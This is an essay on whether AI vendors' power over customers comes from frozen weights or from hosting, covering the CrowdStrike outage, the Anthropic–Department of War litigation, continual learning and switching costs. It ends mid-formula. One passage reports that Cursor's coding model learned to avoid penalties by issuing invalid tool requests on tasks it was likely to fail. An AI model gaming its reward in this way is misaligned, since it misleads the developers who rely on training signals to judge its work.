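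How much experience carries over to a new vendor is an empirical question, and it probably varies within a single firm. An insurer can test any model with a thousand old claims labeled with the correct decisions, or with its written rules for handling fraud. A long prompt that works around one model's tendency to misread dates is much less useful with another model. The theory also holds the quality of each developer's basic model fixed, but differences in quality seem to influence real customers most. A large enough improvement in a rival's model can justify switching even if the customer loses much of its experience.

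### Who owns what a firm has learned

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in 2026 that a firm has no sovereignty unless it can put its own knowledge into the weights of a model it controls. On this view, an insurer that rents a general model depends on another company for something close to its core business, however good its contract is.

One worry behind this is that a model trained on the insurer's claims could learn its methods of spotting fraud, and the vendor could then sell that model to other insurers. Egan and colleagues note, however, that AI companies generally do not train on data from business customers. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would stop training on data sent through its API unless the customer agreed. This restriction does not generally cover consumers' conversations, and Egan and colleagues suggest that consumer subscriptions may be especially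 valuable to vendors for this reason.

If a vendor promises not to train on an insurer's data, the insurer keeps its secrets, but its corrections never reach the weights, so the model it rents doesn't get better at its work. The promise also doesn't make it easier to leave the vendor. If the vendor retires the model or raises its price, the insurer still has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests to move to another model.

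Controlling a set of weights solves some of this, since nobody can retire the insurer's own copy. But Nadella's claim is too strong, because a firm whose examples, rules and tests work with any good model can leave a vendor fairly cheaply without owning any weights. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so a firm that owns one must train another when it moves to a better model. For many firms, a well-kept set of test cases would probably provide more independence than an adapter.

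Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the advice, because it rents out the kind of machines that firms need to train and run their own models. Its fine-tuning service for OpenAI's models would not pass Nadella's test, because the customer never receives the weights. A firm could instead train an open-weight model on Microsoft's cloud and keep a copy of the result. It would then control the weights but would still need machines to run them.

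## Whether frozen weights or vendor hosting gives the power

Step 7 of the argument is that vendors would have less power if models could learn after deployment. The simplest objection is that vendors get their power from running the model on machines they control, and that whether the model learns has little to do with it. Ordinary software, such as a payroll program, does not learn from use either. If the inability to learn gave makers their power, all makers of ordinary software should have about the same power over their customers, and they do not.

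### Programs that stay tied to their makers

An accountant who bought a tax program on a disk in 1995 could use it for as long as she had a computer that could read the disk, even if the maker came to regret a feature or went bankrupt. An accountant who uses a tax program through a website gets whatever version the maker is currently running, and the maker can remove a feature she relies on or close her account. Neither program learns from her work, so the maker's additional power over the second accountant comes from hosting the program.

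Many products fall between the disk and the website. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, describes devices, such as phones and video recorders, that people keep at home but only the maker can change, over a network. He contrasts them with a toaster, whose manufacturer may release a new model with a third slot but does not alter the toasters already in people's kitchens. A tethered device can gain or lose a feature overnight. Zittrain calls such devices "rented instead of owned", even when the customer has paid in full.

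Zittrain's main example is EchoStar, a satellite television company that lost a patent case to TiVo, the maker of an early digital video recorder. In August 2006 a court in Marshall, Texas, gave EchoStar 30 days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units in customers' homes, which meant disabling millions of boxes. The boxes regularly checked a central server for new software, so EchoStar could have complied by loading one update onto it. The order was on hold when Zittrain wrote, and EchoStar had not disabled any recorders. A court could hardly have made the same order about videocassette recorders, because someone would have had to collect them house by house.

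Later legal writing pays more attention to the tether's effect on the market. In *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski point out that buyers of connected products have to ask what the service will cost later, whether they can move their data to another device, and whether they can change providers. They compare such buyers to people captive in an amusement park. These buyers face the switching costs of step 5, even though the makers of their household goods may never have trained a model.

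### CrowdStrike's open channel

A vendor can sometimes change software even when it runs on the customer's own computers. The security company CrowdStrike sells a product called Falcon, which includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers. In July 2024, CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. Customers controlled the installation of new sensor versions and could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent small files describing new kinds of attack directly from its cloud to the sensors.

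One of those files was faulty. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the firms that use CrowdStrike run critical services.

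CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for one type of attack description, which listed 21 values to check, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier file and every automated test had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to read it. The new file required the sensor to check the 21st value, which made it read past the end of its list in memory and crash the whole operating system. The program that checked such files before release was also written for 21 values, so it approved the file.

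A customer that had stayed a version behind could still receive the file if its sensor was version 7.11 or later. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online afterwards but did not restart the ones that had crashed. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help and published instructions for manual repairs. By July 29, ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

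CrowdStrike's customers had the software on their own machines and could delay new versions, much as a customer can pin a snapshot of a hosted model. Neither protection worked against files that CrowdStrike could still send through a channel customers didn't control. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and now lets customers decide where and when to install them. These measures address control of the channel, and they would have been just as useful if the software had been able to learn.

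The same thing could happen with an AI model. A hospital might download a model's weights but run them with the vendor's software, which fetches new filters and instructions every night. The vendor could then alter the model's answers without changing the weights. To prevent this, the hospital has to run its copy on a system the vendor cannot reach.

### The same vendor with and without access

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War has produced unusually detailed evidence about what happens when a vendor loses access to its own model. The Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department said it worried, among other things, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation.

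According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it supplies the model to the Department or one of its main contractors. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see the Department's prompts. Its usage policy is only a contract, which it has no technical means of enforcing. The government offered no evidence against any of this and, by the August ruling, had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

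Anthropic has far more control over its ordinary commercial models than over Claude Gov, the version for national security users. On the commercial models, it runs filters that can intervene during a conversation, and it could limit what Claude Fable 5 did for AI developers without telling them. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The weights are frozen in both settings, so frozen weights cannot explain the difference in control.

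On the Department's systems, frozen weights reduced Anthropic's power. The court described the deployed models as static. To change one, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers tested and approved before use. The Department could therefore count on the model it had tested to stay the same until it accepted another.

Two things limit what this case can prove. The Department got Claude through contractors and cloud companies, so it lacked the independence of a firm that downloads an open-weight model such as Inkling and runs it on its own server. Some of Anthropic's influence is also built into the weights. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the company trains restrictions into Claude, and that these have more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one incident,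 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but the agency would have had the same trouble with a copy on its own machines.

### Removing one cause at a time

The source of a vendor's power can be found more systematically by removing one possible cause at a time and seeing which powers remain. In the first hypothetical case, an insurer's claims model learns from use but still runs on the vendor's machines. In the second, the model is frozen, but the insurer has its own copy of the weights and permission to run and retrain it, and the vendor has no way to change that copy. The table shows how each case affects six powers that a vendor has over a hosted model.

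| Vendor's power over the model in use | If the hosted model could learn | If the customer held the frozen weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining it | Weaker, but the vendor could still limit or reset the learning | Gone for that copy |
| Changing its standing instructions | Unchanged | Gone |
| Filtering or rerouting requests | Unchanged | Gone, except for refusals trained into the weights |
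| Retiring it | Unchanged, and the customer could lose what the model had learned | Gone |
| Raising its price | Unchanged or stronger | Gone if the license is permanent |
| Cutting off access | Unchanged | Gone in practice, though the vendor might sue |

A model's ability to learn from use would matter most for retraining. If the insurer's staff kept correcting the same mistake, the model would eventually stop making it, and nobody would have to persuade the vendor to include the correction in a training run. But the model would learn on the vendor's machines, using the vendor's software, so the vendor could decide which corrections counted, charge extra for the feature or turn it off. Holding the weights gives the insurer more freedom to retrain, but only if it can pay for the work and find people to do it.

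Standing instructions and filters sit outside the weights, so the vendor would still control them if a deployed model kept learning. But customers could lose more when the vendor retired such a model. An insurer that loses a fine-tuned model still has its training examples, whereas a model that had learned from three years of conversations might have skills that nobody had written down. The insurer would lose those skills too unless the vendor found a way to transfer them to the next version.

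The insurer's switching cost limits how much extra the vendor can charge. Learning after deployment would not lower that cost, and could raise it if a rival's model had to start from nothing. If the insurer has a permanent license to its own copy of the model, the vendor cannot raise the price of that copy. The insurer then has to pay for machines, but it can move the same weights to another cloud company if the rent goes up.

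A vendor that hosts a model can cut off a customer by blocking its account, as Anthropic did with several competitors. If the customer has its own copy, the vendor can only claim that the license has ended and go to court. The copy would also keep working if the vendor received a government order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, unless the government also enforced the order against the customer.

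Learning alone would remove none of the vendor's six powers and weaken one, while holding the weights would remove nearly all of them. This count somewhat understates the case for step 7, because the powers are not equally important. An insurer that badly needs its model to learn a new skill may care more about retraining than about the other five powers together. But it would still gain more control over retraining by holding the weights than by renting a model that learned.

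Frozen weights may still add to vendors' power indirectly, by making hosting cheap. A vendor can serve thousands of customers from the same weights because none of them changes the weights. If every customer's model learned separately, the vendor would have to store and load a different version for each, and would lose some of its cost advantage over customers who run their own models. The effect is probably modest, because services such as Tinker already let many customers share one base model while each has its own small adapter, and a vendor could store what each customer's model learned in such an adapter.

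### Dependence on the next version

The table covers only the model a customer is using now. A year later, the insurer with its own copy will have a model with no information about the past year's events, and its rivals will be able to rent a better one. The insurer can run its copy forever, but to get a much better model it has to go back to one of the few firms that train them. That firm can then set a new price, add new restrictions or refuse to sell. On this view, frozen weights do give vendors power, because they make every copy go out of date.

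The appeals court relied on a version of this reasoning when it voted two to one on September 25, 2026, to uphold the Department's exclusion of Anthropic. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

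This is consistent with the California court's account of what Anthropic can do to a model already in use. The two courts applied different statutes, and the appeals judges said they did not dispute the California court's conclusions under the narrower one. The appeals judges also had a narrower question to answer than the one step 7 raises. They had to decide whether the Department could lawfully treat Anthropic's role as a risk, and did not need to measure how much power that role gave the company. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

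The court was right that control over future versions gives a vendor power, but usually less than control over the present one. A vendor that hosts a model can impose a change, while a customer that has been given the weights can test a new version and turn it down. Testing can miss a restriction that only rare requests trigger. The vendor can also bundle changes the customer wants with changes it doesn't, so that the insurer has to accept a new refusal to get better reasoning.

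The two kinds of power also differ in how quickly they hurt. Suppose the model is worth *V* a month to the insurer compared with doing the work without it. If the vendor cuts off a hosted model, the insurer loses *V* every month until it has a replacement. If the insurer holds the weights and the vendor refuses to sell it the next version, it loses nothing at first. As newer models improve, the monthly cost of having the old one rises, say by *d* each month. After *n* months, the total loss is about

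*nV* for the hosted model, and *dn*²/2 for the held one.

Suppose *V* is $100,000, *d* is $5,000, and the insurer needs six months to change suppliers, about as long as the Department allowed for removing Claude from its systems. The insurer would lose $600,000 if it had rented the model and $90,000 if it had its own copy. The old copy would take 20 months to cost the insurer as much each month as having no model. Since the insurer would give up more to avoid the larger loss, the vendor has much more leverage when it hosts the model.

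The result depends heavily on *d*. A software company whose rivals all have the newest model might have a *d* of $25,000, and its monthly loss would reach $100,000 after only four months. An army has a similar problem if its opponents keep upgrading, which makes the appeals court's point stronger for the Department than for most businesses.

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how fast a held model falls behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, a customer's model that was the best closed model in early March 2026 would have been nine points behind by June, a loss of about 2.6 points a month. This may overstate the usual pace, because the period ended with the release of an unusually strong model, Claude Fable 5.

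A model can fall behind on an index without losing value, though. One that sorts insurance claims correctly will still do so after a newer model can prove harder theorems. It may still become a poor bargain, because an insurer that bought its own machines in March 2026 would have missed some of the price cuts that followed. A held model probably stays useful for a year or two in routine work, but for only a few months in businesses that compete on having the best model.

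A customer that needs a newer model can also get one from another vendor. Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Department had many other vendors to choose from. The insurer would still have to pay to switch, but its old copy would keep working, so it could turn down a bad offer and wait for a better one. It would then depend on the small group of firms that train leading models, which is less restrictive than depending on one of them. Having a choice between those firms would not help much if they all adopted the same restrictions or stopped releasing their best models.

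If the insurer's own copy kept learning from use, it could keep up with new claim forms, changes in the law and new kinds of fraud, so the insurer could go longer between upgrades. The copy would probably not gain the improvements in general reasoning that come from a vendor's much larger training runs. Learning would therefore reduce *d* in the formula without bringing it to zero. That gives step 7 some support, but only for customers who hold the weights.

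## Whether models that learn on the job would spread power

An insurer that holds its own weights would gain from a model that keeps learning. But most customers rent hosted models, and some writers expect learning on the job to make those customers more dependent on vendors. If they are right, learning has the opposite effect from the one claimed in step 7. Whether it spreads power depends mostly on which copy of the model keeps the lessons and who controls that copy.

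### Three places to keep what a model learns

Suppose an insurer's staff correct its claims model every day for two years, and the model learns from each correction. With pooled learning, the vendor combines what the model learns from many customers into one shared set of weights, so all of them benefit, including the insurer's competitors. The vendor could instead host a weight fork for the insurer, a separate copy that has learned only from that customer. Or the insurer could hold the weights of an open model and let the model learn on a system the insurer controls.

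| | Pooled learning | Fork hosted by the vendor | Weights the customer holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns what the model learned | The vendor | Whoever the contract names, but the vendor has the only copy | The customer, within the terms of the license |
| Who can undo it | The vendor, for all customers at once | The vendor, or the customer if the vendor offers a reset | The customer, if it saved earlier versions |
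| What leaving costs | Little that is specific to the customer, though its lessons stay behind | Everything the fork learned, except what the customer's records can teach another model | Nothing for a change of cloud company, some relearning for a change of base model |

Legally owning a hosted fork may not help the insurer much, because the fork contains the vendor's base model, which the vendor will not want to hand over. An adapter containing the lessons would be easier to hand over, but it would be useless without the base model.

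The insurer may also need to undo some of the learning, for example if it finds that one team has mislabeled flood claims for a month. If it holds the weights, it can return to the version it saved before the mistake and repeat the good corrections. With a pooled model, only the vendor can go back, and every other customer would lose a month of learning too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a way for a model to keep updating its weights without changing the released file that testers checked, so the holder could always return to that file.

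Cursor already uses a rough form of pooled learning for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This is very frequent retraining rather than strict continual learning, but users would hardly notice the difference.

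The gains Cursor reports are small. In a test on live traffic, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained such requests. Cursor found the fault and fixed it for everyone, but customers had to rely on the company to notice it.

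### Learning across users and within one user

The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users from learning within one user. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's journey improves the traffic predictions for all the others. A Nest thermostat learns within one user, because what it learns about a household's habits is useful only to that household. Pooled learning is learning across users, and a weight fork learns within one user.

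In their model, two firms compete on price, period after period, for the same customers. Firm *i*'s product is worth

*sᵢ* + *fᵢ*(*Nᵢ*)

to a customer. Here *sᵢ* is its value before any learning, and *Nᵢ* is the firm's experience, either with customers in general or with this one. The function *fᵢ* rises with experience until the firm has nothing more to learn. Once both firms reach that point, the one with the higher total wins every period and earns a margin equal to the difference.

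Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins whether vendors learn across users or separately for each user, but it makes more profit when it learns across users. If the insurer has its own fork and gives some work to a rival vendor, the rival's model gets better at the insurer's work, which the insurer can use to bargain later. The leading vendor has to lower its price to make up for that advantage. When vendors pool what they learn, one insurer's work makes almost no difference to the rival's model, so the leader can charge more.

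A fork therefore makes it harder for each customer to leave, but pooling is worth more to the leading vendor. A vendor that did both might be in the strongest position. Each customer would then want to choose the vendor it expected others to choose, because leaving later would be hard and the model's quality would depend on how many others stayed. Customers could therefore all remain with the worse vendor, even if both products were free.

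The same economists, Hagiu and Wright, warn against exaggerating these effects. In *Data-enabled learning* (2021), they argue that learning from data usually locks customers in less than having friends on a social network does. A challenger can often buy data more easily than it can win customers, and a few large hospitals or law firms may supply all the data it needs. More data also tends to stop helping early on. But Hagiu and Wright add that customers can lose out even when the better firm wins, because a leader with weak rivals can offer a worse deal.

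### Whether a lead feeds on itself

Dwarkesh Patel makes the fullest case that continual learning would concentrate power, in predictions published in August 2026. He expects the best model to attract more users with harder work, and their feedback to improve it further, so the returns to being ahead would accelerate. He thinks models that learn would be hard to replace, vendors would press customers to share their sessions, and only large organizations could run separate copies cheaply. He also expects models to become more varied, which suggests power would be less concentrated.

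How much a lead in use is worth depends on how quickly errors fall with experience. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to

*U*^(−*a*),

where *U* is its total use and *a* measures how fast it learns. If two vendors have the same technology but one has had six times the use, its error rate is 6^(−*a*) times its rival's. That is 16 percent lower if *a* is 0.1 and 42 percent lower if *a* is 0.3. If the rival's model mishandles 5 claims in 100, the leader's mishandles 4.2 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

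Actual leads may be smaller. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic had a little less than twice Google's share of the enterprise market at the end of 2025. If usage were proportional to market share, that lead would reduce errors by 6 percent or 18 percent.

The same curve implies diminishing returns. With *a* at 0.1, a vendor that learns from 1,000 copies of a consulting agent has half the error rate of one that learns from a single copy. The next 1,000 copies lower the error rate only from 50 percent of the single-copy rate to 47 percent, and halving it again takes a million copies in total.

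Patel (2025) himself expected something like this eight months earlier. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he guessed that learning from deployment might follow a power law, the kind of curve used here. He doubted that the millionth consultant agent would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He also thought continual learning would arrive gradually, so rivals could study and copy the first version. Earlier advantages that people had expected to compound, such as data from chat users, had done very little to reduce competition.

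The two pieces do not quite contradict each other, because a lead could become more valuable without becoming permanent. But in the 2026 piece, Patel does not explain why diminishing returns would no longer limit the leader.

A lead grows by itself only if customers respond strongly enough to quality. Suppose 1 percent fewer errors attract *b* percent more use. A vendor with 1 percent more use than its rival makes about *a* percent fewer errors, which attracts about *ab* percent more use. If *ab* is less than 1, the lead fades over successive rounds unless the vendor has some other advantage. If *ab* is more than 1, the lead keeps growing.

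The card data on American consumers implied that a provider loses about 4.6 percent of its subscribers for each 1 percent it adds to its price. If customers responded as strongly to errors, *ab* would be 0.46 when *a* is 0.1 and 1.38 when *a* is 0.3. A plausible change in the speed of learning could therefore turn a temporary lead into a runaway one. Cursor has published too few results to show which case is closer to the truth.

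Learning from use would also put a vendor at a disadvantage if it kept its best model to itself. Patel notes that Anthropic had used Mythos internally since February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned from use, a rival's slightly weaker model could have learned from customers during those four months. The pressure to release sooner would help customers who want the best model early, regardless of its later effect on competition.

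### Replacing an experienced employee

Patel says that users currently lose nothing by switching AI models, because he can start a program with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once a model had learned from months of work with a firm, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. Vendors could then demand "pretty hefty margins".

He understates the costs that firms already face when they have fitted prompts, tests and fine-tuned models to one vendor. A hosted fork would add to those costs, though, and would add more the longer a firm used it. Suppose each month of learning raises the fork's savings for the insurer by $2,000 a month, until the fork has learned everything useful after 24 months. If the insurer then switches to a new model that learns at the same rate, it gives up $48,000 in the first month, $46,000 in the second,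 and so on until the new model catches up, for a total of $600,000. Switching after six months would have cost $258,000.

By the switching-cost formula, this would let the vendor charge an extra $25,000 a month over two years, beyond what the cost of moving prompts and retraining staff already allows.

A firm loses much of what an employee learned when she leaves, but it can keep a record of every correction it has given a model, which makes the model easier to replace. As Patel wrote in 2025, a humanlike AI worker could read a firm's whole archive in minutes and pick up the skills of its other AI workers. If a new model could use the insurer's records to immediately learn three quarters of what the fork had learned, leaving the vendor after two years would cost $42,000 instead of $600,000.

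The insurer would need to have those records and be free to train another model on them. The vendor's terms could prevent this, because the records contain the answers its model wrote as well as the staff's corrections. Google and OpenAI, for example, ban using their output to develop competing models. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related complaint from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who says that AI labs train freely on the open internet but restrict businesses from doing the same to their models. A contract that settled in advance whether the insurer could train on the records could be worth more to it than formal ownership of the fork.

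### Who would have to share their work

Vendors generally do not train on business customers' data now, but Patel expects them to want that data badly if use becomes the main way that models improve. They might subsidize firms that share their sessions, much as Google gives away search, and keep their best models from firms that refuse. Firms would see the danger of lock-in, he says, but might accept it to get a model that improved with every session.

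Nadella argues that firms already give up knowledge through their prompts and corrections, on top of the money they pay for AI. According to Nolan, Alex Karp of the software company Palantir has made a similar complaint and says business customers are privately "livid". Nadella and Karp both sell products that are supposed to solve the problem.

Customers may be in a stronger position than this suggests. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most kinds of work. Programmers left a huge public record of their work, but for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that nobody has published a step-by-step record of how founders raise a large round of investment. Vendors could get such data only by putting models to work in firms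 that agreed to share it. He concludes that the holders of this data have far more power than they realize.

The learning curve suggests that customers hold this power more as a group than individually. If 1,000 similar insurers share their sessions and one withdraws, the vendor's total use falls by 0.1 percent. Its model's error rate rises by about 0.01 percent if *a* is 0.1, or 0.03 percent if *a* is 0.3, so the vendor could easily refuse that insurer its best model. If all 1,000 withdrew together, the vendor might have no experience of claims handling to learn from.

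A customer with rare data could bargain alone, and Reed says Ukraine is already using its data this way. But he thinks a vendor's best plan might be to enter an industry and generate the experience itself. Insurers that refused to share their sessions could end up competing with the vendor.

### What a separate copy costs to run

Patel's argument about cost draws on his interview with Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip startup MatX, about how companies train and serve models. To produce the next token in a conversation, chips must read the model's weights from memory and calculate with them. They can read the weights once and use them for many conversations, so a vendor saves money by serving conversations in large batches.

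The efficient batch is the one for which reading and calculating take equally long. Let *C* be the number of calculations the chips can do per second and *M* the amount they can read from memory per second. If the model has *N* weights in total and uses *n* of them for each token, a batch of *B* conversations takes a time proportional to *Bn*/*C* to calculate and *N*/*M* to read. Setting these equal gives

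*B* = (*C*/*M*) × (*N*/*n*).

*Reiner Pope*, a set of study questions based on the interview, puts *C*/*M* at about 300 on modern hardware. Many large models have separate "experts", only some of which process any given token. Assuming DeepSeek V3 uses 32 of its 256 experts at a time, *N*/*n* is 8 and the efficient batch is 2,400 conversations. A model that used half as many experts at a time would need a batch of 4,800. Below the efficient batch size, the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory.

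A large bank whose employees and software agents kept 2,400 conversations going at once could run its own fork efficiently. A lone user's fork would leave about 299/300 of the chips' calculating capacity idle, because the chips would have to read every weight a token needed and use it for only one calculation. Patel's estimate that such a user might face a penalty of 100 times or more is therefore reasonable for a full copy of the model.

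He notes that the argument applies only if what a model learns about a company requires changes to the full weights and cannot fit in an adapter. With adapters, customers share the base model, and the chips read only a small addition for each of them. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, the efficient batch is 300. If 300 lone users have full copies of such a model, the chips read 300 versions of each block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. If each user has a rank-16 adapter instead, the chips read the shared block once and 300 adapters, which are together about as large as 2.3 blocks. The chips then read the equivalent of 3.3 blocks, so a user's penalty falls from about 300 times to about three.

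Adapters therefore remove most of the cost problem if they can store enough. For facts, the evidence is encouraging, since O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern of forgetting whether they trained adapters or all the weights. They also kept twenty adapters separate and pushed each to use different directions in the weights, to try to stop new lessons from interfering with old ones. On harder questions about earlier facts, the model scored 46.7 percent with this method, hardly better than the 45.6 percent when they merged each adapter into the model.

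Larger changes in skill may still require a full copy of the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that companies might be among the first to pay for continually updated versions of a model, trained on their own code and documents. A firm that already pays a senior engineer more than $200,000 a year could accept the expense, but most individuals would not.

### More varied models

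Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today and says they are similar because they trained on roughly the same data. Models that learned from different experience could become more different, which would reduce the danger that every hospital's model fails on the same day. If the faults in ten hospitals' forks had a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, the variance in the number failing would fall from 10 times to 5.5 times that of independent models.

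The benefit depends on the forks staying separate. Patel thinks vendors will eventually work out how to merge them back into the main model, and customers of the same vendor would then all use the same model again. Even separate forks would not make customers more independent of their vendor, because a hosted fork that differed from every other model would be especially hard to replace.

### The case for learning in many hands

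Much of what workers know is useful only where they work. Patel gives the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for this, but each lab prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training program for every small task in every lab. A model that learned from the biologist's ordinary corrections would not need such a program.

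Learning on the job directly counters step 3, the claim that only a few firms can make lasting changes. Anyone who could explain a mistake could change the model without a training team. Small organizations might gain the most, because they can least afford to prepare examples today. Vendors would have little reason to pool lessons that only one lab could use.

Experience could also make up for a weaker base model. An open model that had spent two years processing one insurer's claims might handle them better than a stronger model on its first day.

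Industrial data provide some evidence that a firm can benefit from continual learning on its own data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines five years of maintenance records from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The machines generate too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods that learned new configurations without losing earlier ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. However, predicting when a machine needs repair is a much narrower task than most office jobs.

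The materials for decentralized learning are also improving. Much of the published research uses open-weight models, so anyone who has one can apply the results. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, the coding company Cognition announced a model in November 2026 that it had trained on an open-weight base from Moonshot, as Cursor did. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Nolan cites the software company Vercel's figure that open models carry 29 percent of the traffic through its AI gateway.

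Even Amazon, which sells access to closed models, released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. According to a TechCrunch headline in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the purpose is to protect the "exhaust" from businesses' use of AI. On December 2, Amazon's cloud division announced that customers could run Claude on their own premises. A customer's copy still could not learn unless Anthropic allowed retraining.

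Decentralized learning is realistic for repetitive work at firms with someone to maintain the model, but harder for a small firm such as a two-lawyer office. Each copy that learns separately needs its own tests, because test results from one copy do not carry over to another. A vendor, by contrast, can spread the cost of testing a pooled model over all its customers.

A firm that holds its own weights may still come to depend on its cloud provider. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket about Nadella's advice, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 63 percent of the cloud market. A firm can easily move its weights to another cloud, but it may have to rebuild data stores and training tools that it designed around the old one. Part of the move will become cheaper in January 2027, when European law will stop cloud companies from charging customers to take their data out.

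### How near continual learning is

As of December 2026, no leading lab appears to have released a general-purpose model that learns from ordinary use through lasting changes to its weights. A year earlier, Patel thought labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level could take another 5 to 10 years. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* records a 2025 exchange in which Patel gave even odds of humanlike learning on the job by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave the same odds for the end of 2028.

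Current methods still force a choice between learning new things and keeping old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight of them on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the researchers taught the model to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. A method that only rewrote the prompt improved the finance results by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It used the previous version of the model as a teacher, which kept the new version from drifting too far.

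That kind of method was worse at replacing outdated facts. In tests on monthly changes to Wikipedia, reinforcement learning adapted best but was sensitive to noisy rewards. For now, someone has to choose a method to suit each kind of change, which favors organizations with their own AI researchers.

Another problem with learning from ordinary conversation is that a single comment may imply several changes that apply in different situations, or none that should last. If a claims handler asks for a shorter answer, the model must work out whether she wants all answers shorter or only those about simple claims. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to solve this problem. A wrong guess would annoy one firm if the lesson stayed in that firm's own fork, but it could affect everyone who uses a pooled model.

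Published tests of more ambitious designs have used small models. Google's Titans adds a memory module that updates its own weights while the model is running. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest version in the Titans paper had 760 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Thinking Machines' Inkling. The labs may have tested larger versions privately.

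Pooled learning through frequent retraining is much closer to an ordinary product, since Cursor already sells it. Jackson and colleagues say the company is also exploring versions for particular organizations, which could resemble hosted forks. Customers will therefore probably first use learning models on machines that a vendor controls.

### When step 7 holds and when it reverses

Step 7 holds most clearly for customers that have their own weights and permission to retrain them. They also need open base models to stay reasonably close to the best closed ones, and most of the useful lessons in their work to be specific to the customer. Continual learning would then let a customer improve its model without waiting for a vendor, and make buying the next release less urgent.

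With a hosted fork, the insurer would gain more say over what its model learned, but leaving the vendor would become more expensive each month. The vendor's leverage would probably increase unless the insurer could take its records elsewhere and quickly train another model on them.

Under pooled learning, step 7 reverses if errors fall steeply with use and customers readily switch to better models, because the leader's model then improves with use and attracts still more customers. It can also reverse if the leading vendor gives its best model only to firms that share their sessions, since each firm would have to help the leader to keep up with its own competitors. If extra use improves the model only slightly, pooled learning would have little effect on competition. Vendors are likely to host the first widely sold learning models, so learning on the job seems more likely to strengthen their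 position at first than to weaken it.

If adapters can store most of what a firm needs, even a two-lawyer office could have its own learning model for a few times the price of the shared model. If firms need full copies, continual learning would mainly free large banks and hospital chains from their vendors, and small customers would keep using the shared model.

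## How governments and insiders can use a vendor's control

Control over a hosted model can let a vendor overcharge an insurer. It would also give the vendor political power if the vendor could use it to change how benefits offices, courts and newspapers do their work. People other than the vendor's managers may use this control. A government can order the vendor to use it, and an employee with access to training can use it without telling anyone.

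### When commercial leverage becomes political power

High switching costs are enough for leverage over prices. To change what many institutions do, a vendor also needs them to rely on models for much of their work, to have few other suppliers, and to miss the change or be unable to refuse it. Suppose models draft a share *u* of an institution's decisions, one vendor supplies a share *m* of those models, and staff accept a share *a* of the altered drafts. The vendor can then alter about

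*u* × *m* × *a*

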